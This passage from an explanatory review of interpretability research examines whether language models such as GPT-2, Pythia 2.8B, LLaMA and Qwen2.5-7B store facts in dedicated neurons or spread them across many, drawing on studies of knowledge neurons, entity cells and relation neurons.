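BERT fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. GPT-type models, like most current language models, predict the next token from only the text before it. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the attribution method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, an early GPT-type model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer.

Balogh had already identified 27 neurons in this layer that appear to handle routine work for all kinds of text. Seven are active on ordinary, predictable language. Five push the output towards common words such as "the" and "and", ten suppress wrong candidates, and five detect boundaries between clauses or paragraphs. He calls them routing neurons because their activity reflects whether the layer needs to correct the current prediction.

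On 20 factual prompts, an average of 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons were routing neurons, compared with an expected 0.18 in a random choice of 20. Eight routing neurons each appeared for 16 to 19 of the prompts, even though the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Balogh concedes that the comparison with chance exaggerates the contrast, since routing neurons are influential by definition and attribution selects influential neurons. He puts more weight on the recurrence of the same neurons across prompts.

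Silencing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Balogh proposes that these neurons push the model towards common words, so silencing them lets through an answer that attention has already delivered. In a small further test, he copied the top neurons' activations from a prompt about one country's capital to a prompt about another's, but none of the five attempts transferred the first country's capital.

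For this layer, the results count against all four claims. The neurons are not selective, the model answers better without them, and activating them does not make the model produce the fact, so there is no longer a reason to think that they store it. The layer's remaining neurons did not supply most facts either. Balogh added up their contributions on 160 prompts, and the right answer ranked in the top ten for only 18, with "Paris" ranking 6,092nd as the capital of France.

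It is less clear how far this extends. The last layer is an unlikely place for storage, because earlier layers have largely assembled the answer by then. Balogh himself cites work in which middle layers promote the right answer during recall. *ACE* (2025), a study of knowledge editing, reports a similar division in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, where the final layers mainly generate output and are not the main place of storage. But it also concludes that producing the right word depends on a sparse set of specialised neurons, which fits poorly with the GPT-2 findings.

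Balogh leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons are also routing neurons. The overlap counts suggest that most are not. If a few general-purpose neurons dominated the scores in BERT, facts with different relations would share several neurons, but they share only 0.09 on average.

### Neurons that depend on the wording

The filter in the original method assumes that every phrasing of a fact relies on the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption in GPT-2 and in Meta's LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. For each fact, they located the neurons separately for each phrasing. They then calculated the share of these neurons that appeared for more than one phrasing, and labelled the fact inconsistent if that share fell below a cut-off. The proportion of facts labelled inconsistent under all three versions of the attribution method they used was 42%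 in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B.

These percentages depend on the cut-off, and the average shares are more informative. With the original attribution method, an average of only 3% of an inconsistent fact's neurons in LLaMA3-8B recurred in a second phrasing. Even for facts that counted as consistent, the average was only 16%.

To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers erased facts by setting the weights of knowledge neurons to zero, using either the neurons for one phrasing of a fact or those for all its phrasings together. The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8B. The first three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

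| Facts | Neurons erased | Original phrasing | Other phrasings | Unrelated facts | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One phrasing | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Consistent | All phrasings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | One phrasing | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | All phrasings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For an inconsistent fact, erasing one phrasing's neurons has almost no effect on the other phrasings. Erasing the neurons for all the phrasings together affects all of them, but it also damages unrelated facts and doubles the model's perplexity on ordinary text. So no single phrasing's neurons are necessary for the fact, and the full set is also used for much else. Chen and colleagues found a better compromise by choosing neurons whose scores were high and steady across phrasings. Erasing these gave 0.30 on other phrasings and 0.88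 on unrelated facts, with a 9% rise in perplexity.

They also weakened the strongest attention scores. This lowered the activation of the knowledge neurons for the current phrasing but hardly affected those for other phrasings, so attention seems to select which neurons respond. They conclude that knowledge neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact. Each phrasing would then use different neurons to access the same fact. But the model could also produce these results if it had learned the fact several times, once for each common phrasing.

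### Several sets of neurons for one fact

The same group had already proposed that models hold duplicates. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for them in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT. In their example of a fact with ten knowledge neurons, silencing neurons 1 and 2 makes no significant difference, and neither does silencing neurons 3, 4 and 5, but silencing all five causes a large drop. Either set can apparently support the fact without the other. They call such neurons degenerate, a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. Each set may also help to store other facts, so unlike a plain backup copy, it may not be safe to delete.

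The researchers searched only for pairs of neurons because the number of possible subsets doubles with each added neuron, reaching 1,024 for ten neurons. They kept a pair if silencing either neuron alone lowered the probability by less than a set threshold and silencing both lowered it by more than a higher threshold.

Chen, Cao and colleagues allowed sets of any size in *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024). They grouped a fact's knowledge neurons by the strength of the weights connecting them and kept the groups that could express the fact by themselves. In GPT-2, silencing some of a fact's sets lowered the right answer's probability by 9.3% on average, while silencing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. Silencing more neurons would do more damage in any case, but for facts with two sets, silencing one lowered the probability by 7.9% and silencing both lowered it by 53%, over three times the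 sum of the separate effects. The pairs from their earlier method failed the same test in GPT-2, where silencing both neurons lowered the probability by only 0.9%.

This is the best reply to the complaint that silencing knowledge neurons has too little effect, because a second set may take over when the first is silenced. Each set would then be sufficient on its own, so no single set would be necessary. The evidence is limited because the researchers selected the sets partly for being sufficient, and 44% of the probability remained even when they silenced every set.

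The reply is also a substantial concession. In the conference version of the work, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) stress that the sets "also participate in storing other different facts". If several sets support an association and each set also serves other associations, the storage is much closer to distributed than to dedicated.

### Knowledge neurons as indicators of recall

Researchers still use the attribution method. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, uses it to find and strengthen neurons tied to what a model knows about social bias. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), by contrast, argues that features are a better unit of analysis than neurons.

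A more modest use of the neurons is as a sign that a model is recalling a particular fact. For this, they must be selective but need not store anything. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) takes this approach with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It uses questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" It includes a question only if the models can recall both facts separately. The search kept neurons that appeared in at least 20% of phrasings, a looser filter than the original, and found an average of 22 to 28 per fact. Random pairs of facts shared an average of 1.0 to 3.7 neurons.

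The neurons were 8% to 13% less active on combined questions than on direct questions about each fact. When the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, they were 1% to 17% more active than on direct questions. Silencing the neurons for both facts turned 64% to 92% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 4% to 26% for the same number of random neurons. Amplifying them corrected 31% to 38% of wrong answers, compared with 1% to 18% for random neurons.

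These effects are much larger than those in BERT and suggest that the neurons are necessary for many of the answers. But the comparison with random neurons cannot show that they are necessary for these two facts in particular. General-purpose neurons like those in GPT-2 would also get high attribution scores, and silencing them might disrupt any answer. Silencing the knowledge neurons of an unrelated fact would have tested this better.

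A small experiment in the same study tests whether neurons respond to the fact or to the coming answer, which BERT's web sentences left unclear. It measures the 26 neurons for Paris as the capital of France on eight sentences that all lead the model to "Paris". In LLaMA2-7B, their average activation was about 2.0 when the sentence asked for the capital of France and between 1.1 and 1.4 when it was about the Louvre, the Seine or the Eiffel Tower. The other two models showed the same pattern. The neurons are therefore selective for the fact, but only by degree, since the other sentences activate them more than half as strongly.

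## Athletes and their sports in Pythia 2.8B

Researchers looking for knowledge neurons start with the neurons that most affect an answer and then study what those neurons do. In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) instead began by isolating the part of a language model that recalls one kind of fact. They succeeded, and then tried to work out how the neurons in that part produce the answer. They gave up on this after six or seven person-months, and came to suspect that there might be no readable mechanism.

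Researchers prompted Pythia 2.8B, a GPT-type model with 32 layers, to name the sport an athlete plays. A typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A worked example about Tiger Woods and golf preceded it, to show the model what kind of answer to give without favouring baseball, basketball or American football, the three sports in the study. The researchers kept 1,500 athletes from a longer Wikidata list for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, though some of these answers were probably lucky guesses.

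The team chose athletes because their names share tokens. Adam Smith, Adam Driver and Will Smith are three different people, so a model can't attach facts to "Adam" or "Smith" alone and has to combine the two. The facts are also largely unrelated, so knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball barely helps to predict that George Brett plays baseball. Because a model never has to recall two athletes at the same token, the team expected heavy superposition.

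### Narrowing recall to five layers

The simplified circuit has three stages:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the earlier tokens of the name to the position of its last token.
2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector in which each sport has its own direction.
3. Attention in later layers copies the sport from there to the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

The Google DeepMind team found these stages by working backwards from the answer. They replaced the components' direct contributions to the output, one at a time, with those for an athlete in a different sport. Only a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a block, had much effect. Those heads mostly attended to the last token of the name, so the sport had to be available there already.

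The most important of these heads was head 20 in layer 16. A head applies a linear map to what it copies, so the team could multiply this head's weights by the vocabulary vectors for the three sports to get a readout with one direction per sport. They then replaced everything the model does from layer 16 onwards with this readout. The choice of athletes guaranteed that the original model's accuracy was 100%, and the replacement lowered it to 98%.

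The same readout worked well on earlier layers. The team continued removing parts of the model, replacing their outputs with averages, to see how much accuracy remained.

| What remains of the model | Readout after layer 6 | Readout after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before the readout | about 90% | 98% |
| Only the name as input, and no attention from layer 2 on | 85% | 94% |
| The same, without MLP layer 1 | 81% | 90% |

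Guessing would give about 33% accuracy. Removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 instead destroyed recall. For names of exactly two tokens, also freezing the attention patterns reduced accuracy only slightly further. The input to layer 2 is then the sum of a first-name vector, a surname vector and a constant. The two name vectors come from separate tables, so "Duncan" has different vectors as a first name and as a surname.

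Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the output of the second stage a multi-token embedding, because the model now has a vector for the whole name, much as it has one for each token in its vocabulary. The sentence around the name hardly affects this vector. To test whether early layers ignore distant context in general, they cut ordinary texts down to their last few tokens. The vectors in early layers stayed similar but not identical, so these layers specialise in nearby text only to a degree.

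Layer 6 is a somewhat arbitrary place to stop. The team says almost any layer from 4 to 15 would have worked, and believes the layers after 6 mostly amplify a sport the model has already found. But the team also points out that amplification improves confidence, not accuracy. Accuracy rises by nine points between layers 6 and 15, so either the later layers look up some sports themselves, or the readout, which comes from a head in layer 16, fits the earlier layers less well.

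### Does one neuron join the name and supply the facts?

That left five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. The simplest way for a neuron to recognise a name is to compute a logical AND of its words. For example, a neuron with activation ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), where each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith.

With dedicated storage, each athlete would have their own neuron. The Google DeepMind team tested a version with superposition, which they call single-step detokenization, where each athlete activates many neurons and each neuron responds to many athletes. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond, wrongly, to Tim Jordan. But each athlete has a different set of neurons, so the errors should roughly cancel while the correct facts add up. Every neuron in this scheme takes its input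 directly from the name and outputs all the facts about the athlete, which leads to three predictions.

If each neuron works directly from the name, the five layers should not depend on each other's outputs. The team cut the connections between pairs of MLP layers, again substituting averages. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, since layer 2 might only apply some fixed change that later layers have learned to rely on.

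The scheme also predicts that the same neurons matter for everything the model knows about an athlete. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, silenced the neurons in the five layers one at a time, and measured the effect on each fact. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the year of Jordan's NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years. This result also counts against a single access point for Michael Jordan in these layers, since silencing it should have damaged all nine facts together. However, the result comes from one athlete, and silencing neurons one at a time can miss neurons that matter if others compensate for their loss.

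Finally, the neurons that write the sport should be the ones that compute the AND. For a first name A and a surname B, the team measured

excess = E(A and B) − E(A without B) − E(B without A) + E(neither),

where E is the average activation over names of that kind. The excess is 1 for a perfect AND and 0 for a neuron that merely adds up the evidence from the two names. By comparing each neuron's excess before and after its non-linear function, the team could credit it only with the combining it did itself. In the median case, neurons that write directly to the readout accounted for about 23% of the total excess there. Most of the combining therefore seems to happen in earlier neurons, whose results the later ones use. The team considers this strong evidence against the scheme but is wary of leaning on such a complicated measure, which involved many subjective choices.

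### Hash and lookup

Under the second hypothesis, the first few layers would scramble each name into a nearly random vector, or hash, so that names sharing a token no longer resemble each other. The remaining layers would then match each hash to a sport.

If full names are represented as sums of name vectors, Michael Jordan plus Tim Duncan equals Michael Duncan plus Tim Jordan, so a neuron whose key matches both basketball players must also match at least one of the mixed-up names. Scrambling avoids this by giving each full name a vector at right angles to the others, which lets one neuron respond to the two players without responding to the other names. Different facts about Jordan could also use different lookup neurons, as the test with nine facts suggests.

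A new linear classifier was trained after each layer to identify the sport, using 80% of the names for training and the rest for testing. It scored about 50% on the summed name vectors, before any of the five layers had acted, and improved fairly smoothly from there, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Pure hashing would instead make the sport unreadable in the first few layers, followed by a sudden jump. Familiar names also produced larger MLP outputs than unfamiliar ones as early as layer 1, whereas pure hashing would treat both alike.

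One test favoured the hypothesis. It compared the midpoint of an MLP layer's outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with the midpoint for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The two midpoints would coincide if the layer were linear. On a scale where 0 means that they coincide and 1 means that they are as far apart as if the mixed-up names were random unknown ones, most layers scored 0.6 to 0.7. Layers with randomly shuffled weights scored only 0.2 to 0.4. Training therefore seems to have made these layers better at separating names that share tokens, but the test doesn't show that this is their main function.

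The team concluded that the strong version is false. A weaker version, in which early layers mostly hash but also supply some information about the sport, fits all of these results. However, it would also fit almost any other results, as the team acknowledges.

### A neuron for baseball

The most selective neuron the team describes is number 6,045 in layer 5. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89.3% of the time.

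Fixing this neuron at its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of "baseball" fell from about 85% to 75%. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559, which corresponds to a probability of about 57%. That is a large effect for one neuron among 50,000, but most of the probability still comes from the rest of the model.

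The neuron partly amplifies an existing baseball signal, because its key overlaps with the direction in which it writes. After the team removed from its key the directions that already signal baseball, the neuron still ranked the baseball player higher 83% of the time, so it appears to do some lookup as well. They also tried to isolate what was unique to each athlete by removing everything the athlete's vector shared with the others. The neuron then did only slightly better than chance, at about 60%. The team later realised that even this might come from shared information the procedure had failed to remove.

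The neuron also responds to things other than baseball. In news text it was active in baseball-like contexts and sometimes for cricket, and on Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping". More importantly for the question of storage, it is used for baseball players in general, so it may be close to dedicated to a category, but it is not dedicated to any one athlete's sport.

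### Why there may be nothing to find

After these attempts, the Google DeepMind team asked whether a readable mechanism should exist at all. Their argument concerns pure memorisation, in which earlier examples help with a new one only by showing which answers are common. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers, for example, doesn't reveal Donovan Mitchell's team.

Some features are shared by many examples, such as "the first name is George", while others belong to a single example, such as "this is Michael Jordan". If a shared feature helped a network compute the answer, it would also help with new examples, and the task would not be pure memorisation. In a pure memorisation task, any shared features inside the network must therefore be irrelevant to the answer, and the neurons that produce it must respond to arbitrary mixtures of single examples. A neuron might have an activation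 of 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other values for other athletes. Each neuron is then a small lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of these tables, which training has adjusted until the correct answers score highest.

The memorisation argument implies that there are no useful intermediate groupings of athletes to find, but it does not exclude dedicated storage. A neuron that detects only Michael Jordan would be perfectly readable. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a network could use one neuron per entity, but they think this would be very inefficient and see no reason for training to prefer a readable solution. The case against dedicated neurons therefore rests on capacity.

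Recalling athletes' sports is also not quite pure memorisation. The classifier scored 50% on the summed name vectors, so names carry some information about the sport, perhaps because a few surnames belong to one famous player or because the origin of a name is a clue. The team also trained small networks on pairs of integers with random labels, where no such clues exist, and found them no easier to interpret. They left these experiments out of the posts because the results were uniformly negative, as LawrenceC learned by asking in a comment.

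LawrenceC otherwise agreed with the argument and offered canary strings as a purer case. Some models can recite these unique strings, which people place in documents to detect whether a model has trained on those documents. LawrenceC hoped that researchers could still understand the circuits that use recalled facts without knowing how the model recalls them. The team similarly recommends treating the early layers as a black box and studying what later layers do with the result.

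When a task does have structure, memorised exceptions can use it. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examines models that memorised wrong labels in reasoning tasks. The models still computed the correct answers internally while giving the memorised wrong ones, and disrupting the general computation also disrupted the memorised labels. The exceptions were spread over several input tokens and intermediate results. A memorised wrong label may therefore depend on steps that researchers can understand, even though the label itself follows no rule.

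### Later findings in other models

Nanda wrote in a later review that little work had built on the project. However, auto_circuit's *sports players official* provides the circuit as code for repeating the readout experiments, and *Mechanistic Unlearning* uses the same sports facts to test ways of deleting them. Several papers from 2026 are also relevant to particular stages.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) supports the account of how tokens join. In early layers, attention writes a signal from the preceding pieces of a word, and the MLP combines it with the vector for the current piece. The researchers tested only words that also exist as single tokens, which they split artificially, so it is still unclear whether names like those of the athletes work the same way.

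*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) poses a greater challenge to the lookup stage. In small transformers trained on artificial facts, the vector for each subject came to contain all its attributes, and the MLP only selected the one that the prompt asked for. The MLP still achieved substantial accuracy without retraining after all the facts in the subject vectors were replaced with new random ones, so it can't have been storing the original facts. But each subject in those transformers had its own vector, whereas Pythia must build one for "Michael Jordan" from tokens it shares with other names, which the early MLP layers appear to do. The small transformers may be a better model of what happens once Pythia has built that vector.

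*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) examines which layers a subject's vector has to pass through for the model to recall a fact. The smallest sufficient sets of layers usually have gaps and end fairly early in the model, which agrees with the results for Pythia. For most facts, however, at least one other set of layers also worked. If the same is true for athletes, layers 2 to 6 are enough to retrieve the sport but may not be the only place it is stored. The gain in accuracy after layer 6 could then come partly from a second set of layers.

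### What a failed search is evidence of

Three findings in Pythia 2.8B are positive evidence for distributed storage. The MLP layers depend on each other's results, different facts about one person depend on different neurons, and the clearest single neuron serves a whole sport. These findings count against simple dedicated schemes whether or not anyone explains the full mechanism.

The team's failure to find a sparse account is much weaker evidence that none exists. They tested two specific hypotheses out of what they describe as a large range. Their data also left room for many explanations, since 1,500 athletes across 50,000 neurons is about 33 neurons per athlete. Limited capacity doesn't force these particular facts to share neurons either. Recording which of three sports an athlete plays takes at most 1.6 bits, so all 1,500 facts fit in about 2,400 bits, while the five layers have roughly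 256 million weights. The pressure to share comes from the other facts the model stores, which the team expects to number more than 50,000 but did not count.

Balogh faces the same problem in GPT-2, where he describes the roughly 3,040 neurons in the last MLP layer that he could not classify as encoding distributed knowledge. Failing to interpret these neurons individually does not show that they store facts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the opposite position, and a better search might still find a sparse account of the athletes. A distributed store can also have a simple description at another level. For example, a short formula specifies Nichani and colleagues' entire hand-built layer.

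Roger Dearnaley suggested in a comment on the posts that the team measure directly how widely a fact is spread across the weights. They would retrain the five layers to change one athlete's sport while penalising changes to the weights, then count how many weights changed. Nanda replied that this could not distinguish rewriting the stored fact from adding a new one elsewhere that overrides it, which Nanda believes ROME does. Silencing neurons avoids that problem, but ruling out a small dedicated set would require testing groups as well as single neurons, and 50,000 neurons form 1.25 billion pairs.

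## Neurons for single people and places in Qwen2.5-7B

Yona and colleagues searched the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-7B for neurons tied to a single person or place, whereas the clearest neuron in the Pythia study was tied to a whole sport. Instead of rewording a single fact, as Dai and colleagues had done, they used different facts about the same entity, so that only neurons tied to the entity itself would respond every time. They call these neurons entity cells, after the grandmother cells of neuroscience.

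### Choosing one neuron per entity

The study covers 200 entities from PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata. The researchers started with countries, cities and very famous people, then added other entities in order of popularity. The final list contains 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 other entries, many of them films. For each entity, the researchers wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name.

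Some neurons are always more active than others, so the researchers normalised each activation. They subtracted the neuron's average on 399 general prompts and divided by its standard deviation on those prompts. If a neuron averages 0.2 on general prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, an activation of 1.2 becomes z = 10. They then gave each neuron a stability score for the entity:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z).

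The score rewards neurons that respond strongly and steadily. Here are three invented neurons on three prompts about Dublin:

| Neuron | z on the three prompts | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.82 | 122 |
| B | 4, 10, 16 | 10 | 4.90 | 20 |
| C | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 4 | 0.08 | 196 |

Neuron A scores higher than B because its response is steadier. Neuron C scores higher than A despite a much weaker response, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation inflates its score. A standard deviation that small can occur by chance when there are few prompts and many neurons, and Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 neurons. The study lists 100 attributes for its prompts but reports two prompts per entity, which Yona and colleagues acknowledge can make the choice of neuron unstable. The score also doesn't penalize responses to other entities, so a neuron that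 responded to every city would score well for Dublin.

The highest-scoring neuron for each entity became its candidate cell. For 198 of the 200 entities, this neuron was in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28. Dublin's, for example, is number 3,121 in layer 4. The exceptions were the titles "Power" and "Saw", with neurons in layers 22 and 27. The score does not favour early layers, so their dominance reflects the model itself.

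### Reversing the Obama neuron

To test whether recall depends on a particular neuron, the researchers multiplied its activation by a factor lowered from 1 to −3. They measured recall by the log-probability of the right answers, scaled so that 1 is normal, with unfamiliar names as the baseline. Multiplying the activation of the Barack Obama neuron (neuron 10,941 in layer 2) by −3 cut recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123. Recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996, and the model still wrote fluently.

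The selectivity is impressive, but reversing a neuron is a much stronger intervention than removing it. Suppose four neurons each add one unit to a signal that means "this is Obama". Removing one leaves three units, which may be enough for recall. Multiplying its activation by −3 changes its contribution to −3, which cancels the other three units and leaves zero. Yona and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the neuron is necessary for recall, but the experiment shows only that recall about Obama depends on the direction in which the neuron writes.

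They repeated the test for all 200 neurons and marked 131 as trustworthy, meaning that reversing the neuron substantially reduced recall about its entity without disrupting the model generally. The pass rate was 54% for people and 68% for places. The neurons for Berlin, China, George Washington and Muhammad Ali all failed, so even famous entities did not always have a usable neuron. The automated check also considered whether the neuron was in an early layer, so the 131 are not independent evidence that entity neurons are found in early layers.

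### Injecting a cell without the name

The sufficiency test replaced the name in the question with X, so "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" became "Who is the spouse of X?" At the X, the researchers set the activations in the Obama cell's layer to their average over many entities, which made X resemble an unspecified entity. They then overwrote the activation of the Obama cell alone. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

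The 131 trustworthy cells came with 262 questions, two per entity. With the name in place, the model passed on only 109 of them, and the main result covers just these 109:

| What the researchers put at the X | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus the wrong entity's cell | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus the right cell | 63.3% |

Injecting one neuron succeeded for 41 of 79 entities, and injecting the top five succeeded for only 42. This is the best evidence in the study because the two controls scored low. Their low scores rule out that the model was guessing common answers, or that any strong disturbance at the X would have worked.

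However, Yona and colleagues tried nine injection strengths for each entity and kept the best. A strength of 1 sets the neuron to its usual activation for the entity, and larger strengths multiply the difference between that activation and the neuron's average. If the average is 0.5 and the usual activation for Obama is 4.5, a strength of 200, the highest they tried, gives 800.5. A neuron never reaches such values in normal use. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the strength this way may overstate the result and propose using a fixed strength next.

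### Does each entity have its own cell?

The published table of cells allows a direct check. The 200 entities have 197 different top neurons, because three pairs share one:

| Shared neuron | Entities | Passes the check for |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, number 17,460 | Troy, Helen of Troy | Troy only |
| Layer 2, number 10,473 | Madrid, Atlético de Madrid | Both |
| Layer 1, number 7,726 | Japan, Empire of Japan | Both |

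The small number of shared neurons in a list of 200 is evidence against neurons that respond to whole categories, such as cities. But the names in each pair that shares a neuron end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the last token of the name. These neurons may therefore respond partly to the word "Madrid" itself rather than to the city or the football club. Mexico and New Mexico, the only other pair in the table with the same last word, have different neurons. All 16 of the top neurons in layer 0 fail the check, and many belong to names with an uninformative last word, such as Doctor Who, The Band and Back to the Future.

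The Madrid neuron also shows that a neuron can pass the check without being exclusive to one entity. Reversing it impairs recall about both the city and the club, but checking that recall about Trump is unaffected would not reveal this. The table covers only 200 entities, so nobody knows how many others have the same top neuron.

Tests with altered names suggest that at least some neurons respond to who or what a name refers to, not just its wording. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" had the same top neuron. "FBI" and the agency's full name also shared a top neuron, though they have no word in common, as did "Paris" written in several languages and scripts. A neuron that detected only one particular token could not respond to such different versions of a name. However, all three examples are famous, and the model has probably seen their variants many times.

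### What an entity cell gives access to

Yona and colleagues conclude that the neurons are access points to facts that the model stores in a distributed way. This fits the neurons' early position in the network and the fact that the researchers found them with prompts about many different attributes.

But the injection results do not show where the facts are stored. If the cell's own value vector carried several facts about Obama, injecting the cell would restore them just as well.

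These results are also in tension with those from Pythia 2.8B, where a test on nine facts about Michael Jordan gave no sign of a shared access point. The two studies used different models and methods. The Pythia team silenced neurons instead of reversing them and covered only layers 2 to 6, while more than a third of the Qwen neurons for single people and places are in layers 0 and 1.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, studied Pythia and Phi models. They trained a prompt that makes a model write out a whole name from only the vector at the name's last token. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% for random three-token sequences in Phi-2. Common names were easier to recover than rare ones. Vectors from the middle layers worked best, so an early neuron may only begin to identify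 an entity.

### Weaker results in other models

Yona and colleagues applied the same procedure to six more models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is Qwen2.5-7B with further training to follow instructions, kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its cells passed the check. The cells therefore persist through ordinary further training. This result is weak evidence about other models, since these two share most of what they learned.

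In the table, an injection counts as successful if it restores at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly beats both controls. The 63.3% figure is based on a different criterion.

| Model | Cells passing the check, of 200 | Entities passing injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

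OLMo's injection results look strong, but reversing a neuron in OLMo also reduced recall about the control entity. In the four models from outside the Qwen family, altered names led back to the same neuron in only 30% to 50% of attempts. Qwen3-8B gave mixed results. Its top neurons were again in early layers, but the Obama test was so noisy that the researchers switched to London and Paris. They suggest that differences in training data might explain why Qwen2.5-7B stands out.

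A model without a reliable neuron for each entity may still use small groups of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution identified 257 neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 with especially clear descriptions into six groups. Suppressing the two neurons in the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, so they help to determine which state the answer is about. Neither of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group is dedicated to Dallas, though both contribute to the answer. One responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas.

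In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B without deciding in advance what to look for. They ran ten million prompts and grouped neurons that repeatedly contributed to the same predictions. Their examples concern grammar, fixed phrases, formatting, copying and arithmetic. One group of six neurons makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing any one of the six has almost no effect on this behavior, but removing several impairs it.

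On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer. The examples included no entity cells, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because the search scored neurons only at the last token of each prompt and an entity cell acts at the name, which usually comes earlier.

### Neurons for relations

If an early neuron identifies the entity, something else has to determine which fact about it the model retrieves. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a relation, such as "is the CEO of", regardless of the entity. They tested 12 relations in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their activation distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about the others, then set the activations of the top 3,000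 to zero. That is about 0.4% of the 835,584 units they counted in Llama-2-7B's MLP layers.

For most relations, silencing the neurons noticeably reduced accuracy on 50 facts that had played no part in choosing them, while silencing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The new facts were about different entities, so the neurons must serve the relation in general. Silencing them also reduced accuracy on translated prompts in most of the five other languages tested, which suggests that they don't respond only to the wording of the English prompts. Most of the neurons were in the middle layers.

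The number of neurons that matter varies widely between relations. Silencing 50 neurons cut the model's accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80% to 50%, but the model still answered about 20% of questions about people's occupations correctly with 50,000 neurons silenced. Some neurons serve several relations. The sets for "mother" and "father" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, though the two relations also had many subjects in common. Silencing one relation's neurons sometimes improved accuracy on another, a sign of the interference that Hinton and colleagues expected in shared storage.

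Liu and colleagues also examined 103 facts that the smaller model recalled with 1,000 neurons silenced but not with 3,000. When they silenced only the additional 2,000, the model failed to recall 25 of these facts. It lost the other 78 only when both groups were silenced, so either group could apparently support them. In most relations, the facts still recalled with all 3,000 neurons silenced were more common in a large collection of web text than the facts that were lost. The difference was statistically significant only in the larger model.

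The findings on entity cells and relation neurons suggest that early neurons identify the subject and middle-layer neurons select the attribute. If so, no neuron in either group holds a complete fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). However, the evidence for the two kinds of neuron comes from different models, and none of these studies tested them together.

### Specialisation across twenty models

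Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, asked whether better models concentrate what they know about a topic in fewer neurons. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions for each of 525 Wikipedia topics, such as historical figures, events and places. For each topic, they compared every neuron's average activation on its ten questions with its average on 50 unrelated questions. They then silenced the neurons with the largest differences in every layer after the first five, and calculated

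specialisation = |accuracy on unrelated questions − accuracy on the topic| / original accuracy,

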